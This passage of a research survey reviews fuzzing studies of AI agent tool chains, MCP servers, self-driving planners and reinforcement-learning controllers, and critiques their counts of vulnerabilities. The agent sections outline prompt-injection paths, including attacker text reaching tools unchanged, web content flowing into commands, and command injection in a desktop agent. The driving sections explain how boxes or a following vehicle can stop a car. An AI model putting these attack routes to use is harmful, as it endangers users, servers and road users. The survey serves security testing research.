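Thirteen of the 20 projects ChainFuzzer tested were also in the AgentFuzz study, and both studies used nearly the same list of sinks, yet ChainFuzzer reported more than ten times as many flaws. Longer chains account for much of the difference, and the projects had also changed between the studies. The counting method matters too, because the 365 findings end in at most 199 tools. Many findings must therefore share a tool, and one repair might remove several of them.

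The paper mentions no reports to developers and no CVE identifiers, so it is not yet clear whether the projects accept these findings. "Reproducible" here means the team's own system could trigger the behaviour again.

### VIPER-MCP

Many developers publish tools separately from any agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an agent discover and call the tools on a server. One flawed MCP server can therefore affect every agent that connects to it.

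There are too many of these servers to test each one by hand, and automatic code review produces many false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories for vulnerabilities. They found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses code analysis to find possible vulnerabilities and fuzzing to confirm them. The analysis looks for paths from a tool's arguments to functions that run commands, send web requests or open files. Each alert gives only a location in a file, so a second analysis identifies the tool that contains it. VIPER-MCP then writes requests for an agent connected to the server. A language model scores each attempt on whether the agent called the right tool and how far the argument got along the flagged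 path, and VIPER-MCP changes whichever part failed. This feedback loop makes the confirmation stage a form of fuzzing, but it explores only places that the code analysis has flagged.

One of the flaws was in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the file's path into a system command run with administrator rights. An attacker could write a path that added a second command and gain full control of the container in which bytebot runs.

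VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 new vulnerabilities. The team counted a flaw only if the run produced an observable effect, a stricter standard than ChainFuzzer's rule for commands. The team reported all 106 to the developers, and 67 had CVE identifiers by the time of the paper. A flaw can have a CVE identifier even if the developer has not confirmed or fixed it.

In a separate test on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. That miss rate is misleadingly low, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. According to Sun and colleagues, the ten misses involved types of flaw that the tool doesn't look for, such as database injection. All ten must therefore be among the other 63 servers, where the miss rate is about 16%.

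### 253 bugs in tool servers

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest count of vulnerabilities in tool servers. Its fuzzer sends arguments directly to the tools, without going through a model. The paper justifies this by showing, in six agent frameworks, that an attacker's text can pass through the model and reach a tool unchanged. A tool should therefore check its arguments no matter who appears to have sent them.

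ToFu derives its rules from the tool descriptions given to the agent, because checking only for crashes would miss a tool that opens the wrong file. If a description mentions a file "within the workspace", the tool should refuse files outside it. A language model uses the description to choose from 74 ready-made checks, and those checks, rather than the model, determine whether a run failed.

For example, one server offers a tool that takes the address of a web page and returns a screenshot. ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file's contents. The address was valid and nothing crashed. The call broke a rule only because the tool was described as taking screenshots of web pages.

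ToFu fuzzed each tool for 60 seconds, and the team gave 34 servers a longer run. It started with a list of 13,875 servers, but many would not start or needed an account with some outside service. In the end, 273 servers answered at least one call successfully. ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in them. The reviewers reproduced the bugs and read the code, rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs in 118 servers:

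| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning dangerous input unchanged in the output | 115 |
| Opening files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting input forge entries in a log | 58 |
| Sending web requests to forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Exposing data | 5 |
| Running injected system commands | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The first and third types make up 68% of the total, and both usually need another weakness before they do damage. For instance, returned input can run as a script only if a browser displays it as part of a page. The 79 file, web request, data and command bugs are closer to what AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP report. The evaluation includes no CVE identifiers or replies from the servers' developers.

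Some of the failures affected the team's own machine. One server deleted files outside its workspace during the tests, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

A short run finds only a sample of the bugs. In three runs with the same settings, ToFu reported 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. The share of affected servers, 118 of 273, also can't be generalized to all tool servers, because the sample leaves out most of those that need an account.

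### Tools that are meant to run code

Many agents include a tool for running programs because writing and testing code is one of their main uses. By the reasoning in TensorFlow's policy, a user who gets such a tool to run a program gains no new ability. The four projects handle this case differently.

Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed for privileged operations, but their system, VIPER-MCP, does not always apply this rule. When Ananto and colleagues ran it on their 273 servers, it confirmed 11 exploits, four of them in tools whose purpose is to run the caller's code or commands. One of these tools runs scripts on a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent sent it a script that reads a system file, and the language model that judges the results accepted this as an exploit. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, and its reviewers also considered what each server was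 for. The four cases show that a language model can mistake normal use for an attack, but they are not among the 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues reported, and Ananto and colleagues were testing a competitor to ToFu.

AgentFuzz has no stated rule, but many of its findings are convincing because the attacker is a remote user of somebody else's server, and a document search doesn't need to run that user's code. Five of the 34 exploits also had to escape a sandbox, which the developers had presumably set up to contain such code.

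ChainFuzzer does not filter out tools meant to run code, and in 200 of its 365 findings the test data ends up in a command or program code. In 135 of these, the data came from the user. Whether they are vulnerabilities depends on who the user is and what the application allows, which the paper does not examine case by case. In the other 65, the data came from outside content such as a web page. These are more likely to be vulnerabilities, because a user's permission to run code does not extend to whoever wrote the page. But ChainFuzzer had tuned its requests until the agent reliably followed the chain, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary request would lead an agent to carry data from a stranger's page into a command or code.

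## Safety violations in automated driving

In the agent studies, a run failed when data reached a place it should not have. A driving system's output is the car's movement, so a fuzzer can check it directly against rules about collisions, traffic law and getting stuck.

### How a driving system is fuzzed

A driving system works in a loop as the car moves. Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, record the surroundings. Perception software uses these recordings to list objects and estimate the car's position. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

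Fuzzers test driving systems in a simulator, where each input is a scene. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presented DriveFuzz, which starts from a nearly empty scene with a map, a starting point, a destination and sunny weather. It first checks that the driving system can complete this trip. Then it adds vehicles, pedestrians and invisible slippery patches, and changes the rain, fog or height of the sun. Some of these vehicles and pedestrians obey the traffic rules, while others carry out a fixed series of manoeuvres, move in a straight line regardless of traffic, or stand still.

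To keep the scene physically possible, DriveFuzz places everything before the run begins, keeps a few metres between vehicles, and limits other vehicles to 20 miles per hour and pedestrians to 6. Without these constraints, a pedestrian could appear directly in front of the car, and no driver could avoid the collision.

DriveFuzz uses three oracles to decide whether a run fails. They check whether the tested car hits anything, commits a traffic violation (speeding, leaving its lane or running a red light), or stands still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. If the perception software misidentifies an object but the car still drives correctly, DriveFuzz reports nothing.

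An average run took 150 seconds, and the simulator used 94% of that time. One simulator can therefore complete fewer than 600 runs a day, whereas ConFL called each library operator it tested 10,000 times. With so few runs, a driving fuzzer has to select each scene carefully, and code coverage helps little with that. When Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware for six hours, coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, although the car kept behaving in new ways and breaking more rules.

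### A mutation in numbers

Most driving fuzzers choose scenes by how close the car came to a collision. The simplest measure is the minimum distance between the tested car and any other vehicle or pedestrian. Another is time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. If a scene has *N* conflicts with time gaps Δ*t<sub>i</sub>*, its score is

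*F* = (1/*N*) Σ(3 − Δ*t<sub>i</sub>*) + (3 − Δ*t*<sub>min</sub>)

The first term is the average closeness of the conflicts, and the second gives extra weight to the closest one. A higher score means a more dangerous scene.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that another car drives at 10 metres per second and merges into the tested car's lane. It reaches the merging point 8 seconds into the run, and the tested car gets there at 10 seconds. The gap is 2 seconds, so the score is (3 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 2.

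The other car arrives first, so the fuzzer slows it down to narrow the gap. One of its mutations lowers the car's speed by up to 2 metres per second for a period that is as long as the gap and ends when the car would have arrived. Here the car drives at 8 metres per second from second 6 to second 8, which leaves it 4 metres short of the merging point. It needs another 0.4 seconds at its normal speed to get there. If the tested car doesn't react, the gap shrinks to 1.6 seconds and the score rises to 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8.

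The fuzzer keeps the new scene and mutates it again. A sound driving system would brake as the other car merges and stop the gap from closing, but a faulty one may let the gap shrink until the cars collide.

DriveFuzz also looks for clumsy driving, even when no other vehicle is near:

score = −(*A* + *B* + *T* + *O* + *U* + *c*/*d*)

*A*, *B* and *T* count the simulation frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. *O* and *U* count the frames in which the car turns more and less, respectively, than the steering should produce. *d* is the minimum distance, and *c* is an adjustable weight. DriveFuzz continues with the scene that has the lowest score. If *c* is 1, a run with three frames of hard braking and a minimum distance of 2 metres scores −3.5. A smooth run in which the car comes within half a metre of another car scores −2, so DriveFuzz would continue with the scene from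 the first run.

### The first driving fuzzers

AV-Fuzzer (2020) tested Baidu's Apollo. According to Kim and colleagues, it controls two other vehicles that always start from the same positions. It divides the scene into five time slices and gives each of these vehicles a speed and a manoeuvre in each slice. A genetic search then alters a set of these scenes at random over many generations, favouring those in which the tested car came closest to another vehicle.

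AV-Fuzzer found five kinds of collision in Apollo. Apollo hit a vehicle that was overtaking it, a vehicle that cut in, and a vehicle in the lane it was trying to enter. It ran into the back of a vehicle that braked suddenly. It also detected two neighbouring vehicles as one and hit one of them.

DriveFuzz covered many more situations. In about a week, Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs in the open-source driving system Autoware, the CARLA simulator, and Behavior Agent, a simpler driving system that comes with CARLA.

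| Software | New bugs | Confirmed by the developers | Exploitable, according to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| Behavior Agent | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| CARLA simulator | 3 | 2 | Not assessed |

Of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems, the team attributed 22 to faulty logic, six to missing features and two to bad settings. Seventeen of the 30 were in the planning software. Fuzzing only the trained models would have missed most of these violations, because they came from ordinary programming mistakes or omissions.

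Kim and colleagues consider 28 of the 30 bugs exploitable by an attacker who controls only things outside the car. For 11 of these, the attacker needs an object, such as a parked vehicle or something less than about 50 centimetres high beside the car's path. For the other 17, the attacker has to get the car to a suitable place, for instance by sharing a map link to a destination the car cannot reach.

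This standard for "exploitable" is generous. Four of the bugs are missing features, since neither system tries to avoid a vehicle that approaches from the side or from behind. An attacker would exploit them by driving into the car, which would endanger the occupants of almost any car. Another bug requires a downhill slope of more than 30 degrees, far steeper than ordinary roads, that suddenly levels out. Those five bugs are poor evidence of a security risk, but others are more convincing, such as the one in which Behavior Agent stops indefinitely because another vehicle has parked on the pavement.

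Kim and colleagues also argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 bugs they found (33 new and one already known). They based this on AV-Fuzzer's design and source code, and did not report running it on the same systems. The argument is reasonable for bugs that involve traffic lights or slippery roads, because AV-Fuzzer looks only for collisions between vehicles.

### From a parked vehicle to a faulty distance check

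In one DriveFuzz scene, Autoware turns at a junction partly blocked by a stationary vehicle. Autoware detects the vehicle and begins the turn, but the edge of its car's bumper hits the stationary vehicle. The collision oracle stops the run.

DriveFuzz records all the messages that the parts of the driving system exchange, so the team could replay a run and check each part in turn. They checked whether the sensors read the scene accurately, the perception software interpreted it correctly, the planner found a feasible path, and the controller issued suitable commands.

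The fault was in how two parts of Autoware handled distance. The perception software treated the car as a single point and measured the distance to the obstacle from the car's centre. This did no visible harm by itself, but the planner used that distance to decide whether the obstacle blocked the path, and it didn't allow for the car's size either. During a turn, when the corners of the car swing outside the path of its centre, the planner accepted a path that was too narrow.

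The team then moved the obstacle to see how often this would happen. Autoware hit it only when its distance from the car's starting position was between 14.60 and 15.26 metres. An attacker would have to place the obstacle within that 66-centimetre range, which is about a third of the width of a mid-sized car. A few hand-written test scenes could easily miss such a narrow range.

Behavior Agent has a bug in its planner. To save computing time, the planner checks for obstacles only in the car's current lane, so when the car turns or changes lanes, it ignores vehicles in the lane the car is about to enter.

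### Objects beside the road that stop a car

A driving system can also fail by being too cautious. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to make a car stop or abandon a necessary manoeuvre when its way is clear. They assumed an attacker who can leave a cardboard box or a bicycle beside the road, stand on the pavement, or drive another vehicle normally, but cannot hack the car or interfere with its sensors.

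One of the flaws they found is in the code that Apollo 5.0 uses to decide whether a lane is blocked. Apollo adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to every stationary object, even if the object is outside the lane. If two boxes stand on either side of a narrow city lane, right at its edges, the calculation is:

1. The lane is 2.7 metres wide.
2. Apollo subtracts 0.4 metres on each side, which leaves 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres.
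3. The car is 2.11 metres wide by default, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked.

The car stops in front of an empty lane. By the same arithmetic, the boxes could each be up to about 10 centimetres outside the lane. The car still stops if they are up to 5 metres apart along the road. Autoware has a similar flaw with a larger margin of 1.2 metres, so each box can be more than 80 centimetres outside a lane of this width.

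#### How PlanFuzz finds them

A collision is easy to recognise, but a tester needs a rule to decide when a car is wrong to stop. Wan and colleagues wrote these rules, which they call planning invariants. Each one specifies a driving situation, where surrounding objects may be, and what the car should do. For example, a car following its lane should keep driving if all stationary objects are outside that lane.

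The fuzzer PlanFuzz tests only the planner. It starts from simulated drives in eight situations, such as changing lanes or crossing a junction. It gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so a failure can't be due to faulty perception. PlanFuzz adds objects at random, and if one breaks the limits in the invariant, for example by standing in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted position.

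The planner's decision gives the fuzzer little guidance, because the car either stops or it doesn't. PlanFuzz therefore uses values from inside the code to measure how close the planner came to the wrong decision. If the calculated space is 2.5 metres and the car needs 2.11, the difference is 0.39 metres. Moving a box 20 centimetres closer might reduce this to 0.19 metres, and PlanFuzz would rank the new position higher even though the car still drives on.

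PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and two in Autoware. The team confirmed that the seven Apollo flaws were also present in version 6.0.

| System | What the car is doing | What the attacker adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A vehicle close behind | The car never changes lanes |
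| Apollo | Passing a blocked spot in the opposite lane | A vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked spot in the opposite lane | A box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing a junction with traffic lights | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
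| Apollo | Crossing a junction with stop signs | Parked bicycles | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following its lane | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw from suitable starting scenes, compared with 208 seconds without guidance from the code. A general-purpose fuzzer with no built-in information about traffic found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours.

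The lane-changing flaw comes from another fixed margin. Apollo treats a lane as occupied if any part of a nearby vehicle is within 2.5 metres of the lane's centre. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a 2.11-metre-wide vehicle in the middle of the neighbouring lane has its edge 3.5 − 1.055 = 2.445 metres from the first lane's centre. An attacker who follows the car closely can therefore keep it from changing lanes, and may prevent it from reaching its destination.

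#### How realistic the attacks are

Wan and colleagues ran three of the attacks on complete driving systems in a simulator, more than ten times in total. Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and was still there half an hour later. Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it treated two parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first. In the third attack, a following vehicle made Apollo give up a lane change.

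The team also tested the Autoware flaw with real objects. They marked a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and set up a cardboard box and a rubbish bin. For safety, a person drove a car with a lidar sensor between them. When the team later fed the recorded data to Autoware, it output a decision to stop in every frame. This shows that Autoware's perception software detects real objects well enough for the attack to work, though no self-driving car stopped during the test.

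These flaws are security vulnerabilities because an outsider can take a car out of service with a few cheap objects. They also lead to safety violations, because a car that stops for no reason blocks the road, perhaps in front of a fire station, and sudden braking can cause the vehicle behind to hit it. This can also happen by accident, since rubbish left beside a narrow road could have the same effect as an attacker's boxes.

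The developers might dispute some of the findings. Wan and colleagues attribute only one of the nine to a likely coding mistake and the other eight to overcautious settings or logic. If Apollo's developers reduced the 0.4-metre margin, the car might pass too close to a real obstacle. The team suggests a margin that depends on speed, but leaves its design to future work. Their report of no false positives also depends on the invariants they wrote. For example, many people would expect a car to stop for a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing, though it is harder to defend a car that never moves again.

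### Newer fuzzers for Apollo

More recent studies mainly try to find a wider variety of violations. Chen and colleagues explain that this is necessary because a fuzzer that always selects the scene with the smallest distance soon produces many versions of the same near miss. In a sample of 100 consecutive AV-Fuzzer runs, most collisions were of one type.

Their fuzzer first looks for scenes with as many conflicts as possible, even if none is close to a collision. It then takes the scene with the most conflicts and changes the speeds of the other vehicles, as in the merging example, until one conflict becomes a collision. Without the first step, the fuzzer found seven types of collision instead of 11. When random changes also replaced the targeted ones, it found only four.

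*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented Causal-Fuzzer, which estimates which vehicles influence the outcome of a scene. It divides the area around the tested car into 32 zones and records at each moment which zones contain a vehicle, what the car is doing, and whether a violation occurs. A statistical model then estimates which of these variables affect which others. In one example, a vehicle in the opposite lanes had an estimated effect of 0.04 and one in the neighbouring lane 0.73, so Causal-Fuzzer would usually change the second. Half the time it makes random changes, to avoid depending too much on these estimates.

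*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) presents another fuzzer, SLaFE, which uses GPT-4o-mini to help choose the scenes. The model turned ten Chinese and American traffic rules into descriptions of scenes in which a car could break them. For the rule about pedestrians on a crossing, the description includes a crossing, a person walking on it and a car about to drive through it.

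SLaFE then calculates what share of the area the car can reach is in the zone that the rule forbids. If the car can reach 60 square metres and 15 of them are on the crossing, the score is 15/60 = 0.25. SLaFE adds or moves other vehicles to increase this share. It also reuses promising scenes for similar rules, because a scene that almost makes the car run a yellow light may need only a different signal to make it run a red one.

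All three studies tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator:

| Fuzzer | Compared with | Result | Best result among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Fuzzer | Random testing, AV-Fuzzer, DoppelTest | 98.4 violations in 12.9 patterns | 42.4 violations (DoppelTest); 6.8 patterns (AV-Fuzzer) |
| Two-stage fuzzer, straight road | AV-Fuzzer, MOSAT | 310 collisions of 11 types | 302 collisions (AV-Fuzzer); 9 types (MOSAT) |
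| Two-stage fuzzer, whole map | Legend | 178 collisions of 13 types | 110 collisions of 11 types |
| SLaFE | AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, LawBreaker, ABLE, AutoFuzz, VioHawk | 10 of 10 rules broken | 9 of 10 (VioHawk) |

The figures for Causal-Fuzzer and the two-stage fuzzer are averages over a few runs. Tang and colleagues ran each fuzzer twice for ten hours in each of four road situations. Chen and colleagues ran each fuzzer three times for 1,600 simulations.

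SLaFE made Apollo break each of the ten rules at least once, but this result doesn't show how many faults were responsible. Four of the rules are about where a car may park, which matters less for safety than running a red light. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz found violations of none of the ten, but they don't check parking rules, so they could not have succeeded on those four. SLaFE took 5.1 minutes per rule on average and VioHawk 9.0 minutes. This comparison also favours SLaFE, because its time for each rule starts only after Apollo has broken the previous one, and SLaFE may already have prepared useful scenes by then.

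### Who caused the collision

A collision in a simulator shows a fault in the driving system only if the system could and should have avoided it. Chen and colleagues therefore count only collisions that they attribute to the tested car. When both vehicles are in the same lane, their fuzzer changes the other vehicle's speed only if that vehicle is in front, because a driver who runs into the tested car from behind is usually to blame. They don't explain how they judged less obvious cases. Their fuzzer can slow a vehicle by 6 metres per second in one second, which is hard emergency braking. Fault then depends on how closely the tested car was following and whether it had time to react.

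Tang and colleagues count a violation whenever the tested car touches another vehicle or fails to reach its destination. Causal-Fuzzer records which vehicle caused a collision, judging by the vehicles' speeds and whether either crossed a lane marking. But the totals don't separate collisions caused by the tested car from those caused by other vehicles, and the paper's example is a collision caused by another vehicle. Some of the 98.4 violations may therefore reveal no fault in Apollo. The comparison used the same definition for every fuzzer, so this is less of a problem for the ranking than for the totals.

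### Many collisions from a few faults

The totals also include many repeats. The 310 collisions on the straight road belong to 11 types, an average of 28 per type. AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions, 302, but only five types. Causal-Fuzzer found 2.3 times as many violations as the next-best fuzzer, but only 1.9 times as many patterns.

Even the number of violation types does not measure the number of bugs, because two types can come from the same line of code and a single type can have several causes. Chen and colleagues sorted collisions into types by watching how the vehicles moved, which they acknowledge is subjective. Tang and colleagues count patterns with the same causal model that guides their fuzzer, so the count favors their fuzzer over those with other goals.

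Repeated violations from the same bugs also affected the test of DriveFuzz's guidance. In six hours on Autoware, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 violations with its driving-quality score and 10 without it, but the 19 came from only three bugs. The score clearly helps produce violations, but this test doesn't show that it helps find more bugs.

The 33 bugs from DriveFuzz and the nine from PlanFuzz are smaller counts but better evidence, because both teams traced them to causes in the software. PlanFuzz counts two findings as separate only if different decisions in the code produced them.

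### When the simulator is at fault

Three of the 33 bugs DriveFuzz found were in the simulator, CARLA. In one run, Autoware made a left turn too wide and crashed into a building. The recorded commands showed that Autoware had steered further and further left as it drifted off its path, but CARLA had not applied the steering properly. A tester who looked only at the collision would have blamed Autoware. In another case, a CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane, and the car got stuck there.

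The third bug made CARLA occasionally produce inconsistent results, so a car might pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. CARLA's sensors can also miss violations. When the team deliberately steered the car out of its lane in 100 scenes, the lane sensor failed to detect this in four of them.

Kim and colleagues found these problems by examining the cause of each failure. That takes much longer than counting collisions, and few teams could do it for hundreds of them. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often a collision recurs when they rerun the same scene, so it is unclear how many of their collisions depend on chance or on the simulator.

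### Old versions and few confirmations

The driving software in these studies is much older than the fuzzers. Wan and colleagues described Apollo 6.0 as the latest version in January 2022. The 2025 and 2026 studies all tested the next major version, 7.0, and two of them used LGSVL releases from 2021. Using an old version makes it easier to compare a new fuzzer with earlier ones built for the same software. But Chen and colleagues mention that Apollo receives updates every week. Their results are good evidence about fuzzers but weak evidence about the current Apollo or any commercial robotaxi.

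Developers have confirmed few of the findings. Kim and colleagues reported all their bugs, and by publication the developers had confirmed eight of the 30 in driving systems and were still reviewing the rest. The main text of the PlanFuzz paper mentions no confirmation, and neither Tang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues mention reporting their collisions to Baidu.

### What one car maker uses

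Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked engineers at a long-established car maker what they thought of recent research on testing. The engineers first listed 12 open questions and rated their importance. The two rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, concern end-to-end driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving commands. The next, at 4.2, is how to show that a simulation is realistic enough to trust. The researchers then selected 17 papers on end-to-end systems, and 21 engineers assessed them.

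The company already uses some related methods. The engineers mentioned statistical techniques that estimate how likely rare failures are by generating increasingly dangerous scenes, and tests that try to cover as many real traffic situations as possible. In another method, which the engineers considered highly relevant, trained vehicles create a risky situation and a fuzzer then makes them brake or change lanes.

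One of the 17 papers presented AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that also appears in the SLaFE comparison. The engineers found it promising but could not readily adopt it, because many of their test scenes are recordings of real drives that they cannot freely change. They also objected to unrealistic scenes and to methods that need several complicated tools. They wanted a common framework for comparing the methods before choosing one.

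The engineers gave low priority to a method that finds deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles wait for one another, because they considered collisions more critical. They might judge the needless stops that PlanFuzz finds in the same way, but they were not asked about them. The 17 papers did not include AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, PlanFuzz or Causal-Fuzzer, and the engineers all work for one company, so the review can't show how widely the industry uses such tools.

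Moving to end-to-end systems would also affect some fuzzers more than others. DriveFuzz only needs to control the scene and observe the car, so it could test a neural network in much the same way. PlanFuzz depends on the planner's code, where it can compare a calculated space with the car's width. For neural networks, Wan and colleagues suggest using gradients instead, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, but they have not tested this.

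## Safety violations in aircraft, robots and other learned controllers

Learned controllers include neural networks that drive cars and systems that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other, keep walking robots upright or move robot arms. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a higher numerical reward when things go well. Unlike PlanFuzz, most fuzzers for learned controllers observe only what the machine does.

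### Why the whole run has to be tested

A *state* describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. A *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the series of states and actions over a full run.

A single odd action by a controller rarely matters, so a tester can't judge a controller one output at a time, as they can an image classifier. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) demonstrated this in *MDPFuzz* with a policy that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. They ran 1,000 ten-second drives, each with 100 decisions, and forced the steering fully left or right at random moments. Forcing one decision per drive never caused a collision. When they forced half of all decisions, only 11.5% of the drives ended in a collision.

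Conversely, a series of reasonable-looking actions can end in a crash. In one of the team's examples, a car starts from a standstill, clear of everything around it, and accelerates without turning the wheel. Neither action is strange at the start, but after five seconds the car hits a fence.

### How MDPFuzz works

MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, because a change halfway through could make another vehicle jump from one place to another. It works as follows:

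1. Sample starting states at random, for two hours in most of the experiments, and run the policy from each.
2. Estimate how sensitive each start is. MDPFuzz shifts the start by a small random amount Δ, runs the policy again and calculates |*r* − *r′*| / ‖Δ‖, where *r* and *r′* are the total rewards of the two runs.
3. Pick a start, favouring sensitive ones, change it slightly and check that it is still valid.
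4. Run the policy from the changed start, and save the start if the run ends in a crash.
5. Otherwise, keep the changed start for more mutations if its run earned less reward than the run it came from, or if its sequence of states was unfamiliar.

A low reward can signal trouble before anything crashes, for instance when a car runs a red light. To measure familiarity, MDPFuzz estimates a probability density for the whole sequence of states:

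*p* = *p*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) × ∏ *p*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) / *p*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *p*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) reflects how common a state has been in earlier runs, and *p*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) how common that pair of successive states has been. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is the defining property of a Markov decision process, the "MDP" in the tool's name. In the paper's example, a new run has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps its starting state and updates the estimates. A similar run would then have a density of about 0.048 and no longer count as unfamiliar.

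The team fuzzed five systems for 12 hours each and averaged the results of three runs:

| System | What counts as a crash | Changed starts tested | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in CARLA, reinforcement learning | Collision | 3,477 | 162 |
| Car in CARLA, trained to imitate an expert | Collision | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | Collision | 161,543 | 136 |
| Coop Navi, a game with several agents | Collision between agents | 531,200 | 81 |
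| BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot | Fall | 6,602 | 124 |

These totals are a poor guide to which policy is safest, because some simulators run much faster than others. About one in 22 changed starts led to a crash for the first car, compared with one in 1,200 for the aircraft system.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to continue or to turn weakly or strongly left or right. The original system looks up its advice in a large table. Pang and colleagues tested a version that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks to save memory, so the 136 crashes are not evidence of a fault in the original.

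### Doubts about the search for unfamiliar runs

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes with the familiarity measure than without it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni et al., 2024) found the opposite in most cases, and also found serious bugs in the original code. In Coop Navi, for example, the fuzzer stored the final state of each run instead of the starting state, so later runs began where earlier runs had ended.

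The replication team rewrote MDPFuzz from the published description and compared it with random testing and with a simpler version that used only reward and sensitivity. Each method ran 5,000 tests on each of seven systems. The simpler version found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz on all seven, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on the aircraft networks. It was also faster because it did not calculate familiarity, which on every system except CARLA took MDPFuzz more time than testing the policy. Both fuzzers outperformed random testing on six of the seven systems, which suggests that reward and sensitivity are useful guides.

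A measure of novelty that takes less compute might still help. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CureFuzz, a fuzzer that measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first network's output for each state the fuzzer meets. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar kinds of state and improve with repetition, so the prediction error measures novelty. CureFuzz combines this error with sensitivity and low reward to choose which starting state to change next.

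CureFuzz found more crashes than the original MDPFuzz on all five systems, including 268 compared with 183 on the aircraft networks and 658 compared with 126 on BipedalWalker. Many of the crashes were similar. When the team divided the possible states into a fine grid, CureFuzz's 268 aircraft crashes fell into only 17 cells and MDPFuzz's 183 fell into 9.

A larger comparison by Kang, You and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reversed the ranking. They ran each of five fuzzers and random testing five times, for 12 hours per run. They used the version of MDPFuzz that followed the replication. The other three fuzzers were G-Model, which generates unusual starting states with a diffusion model; SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs that resemble earlier ones; and QDFuzz, which searches for crashes that differ in behaviour.

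| Method | Crashes, BipedalWalker | Crashes, CARLA | Groups of similar crashes, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but its crashes in CARLA fell into only two groups, fewer than random testing found. CureFuzz did poorly on BipedalWalker partly because it discards starting states aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours. Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on BipedalWalker, so a new fuzzer's crash count means little unless it is compared with that of random testing.

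Kang and colleagues also define "crash" too broadly. In CARLA, they count a car as crashed if it hits something or fails to arrive within 200 steps. In MountainCar, their third system, a "crash" means that the car didn't get up a hill in time. That is poor performance, and it would be a safety violation only if a safety rule required the car to reach the top.

### What happens after repair

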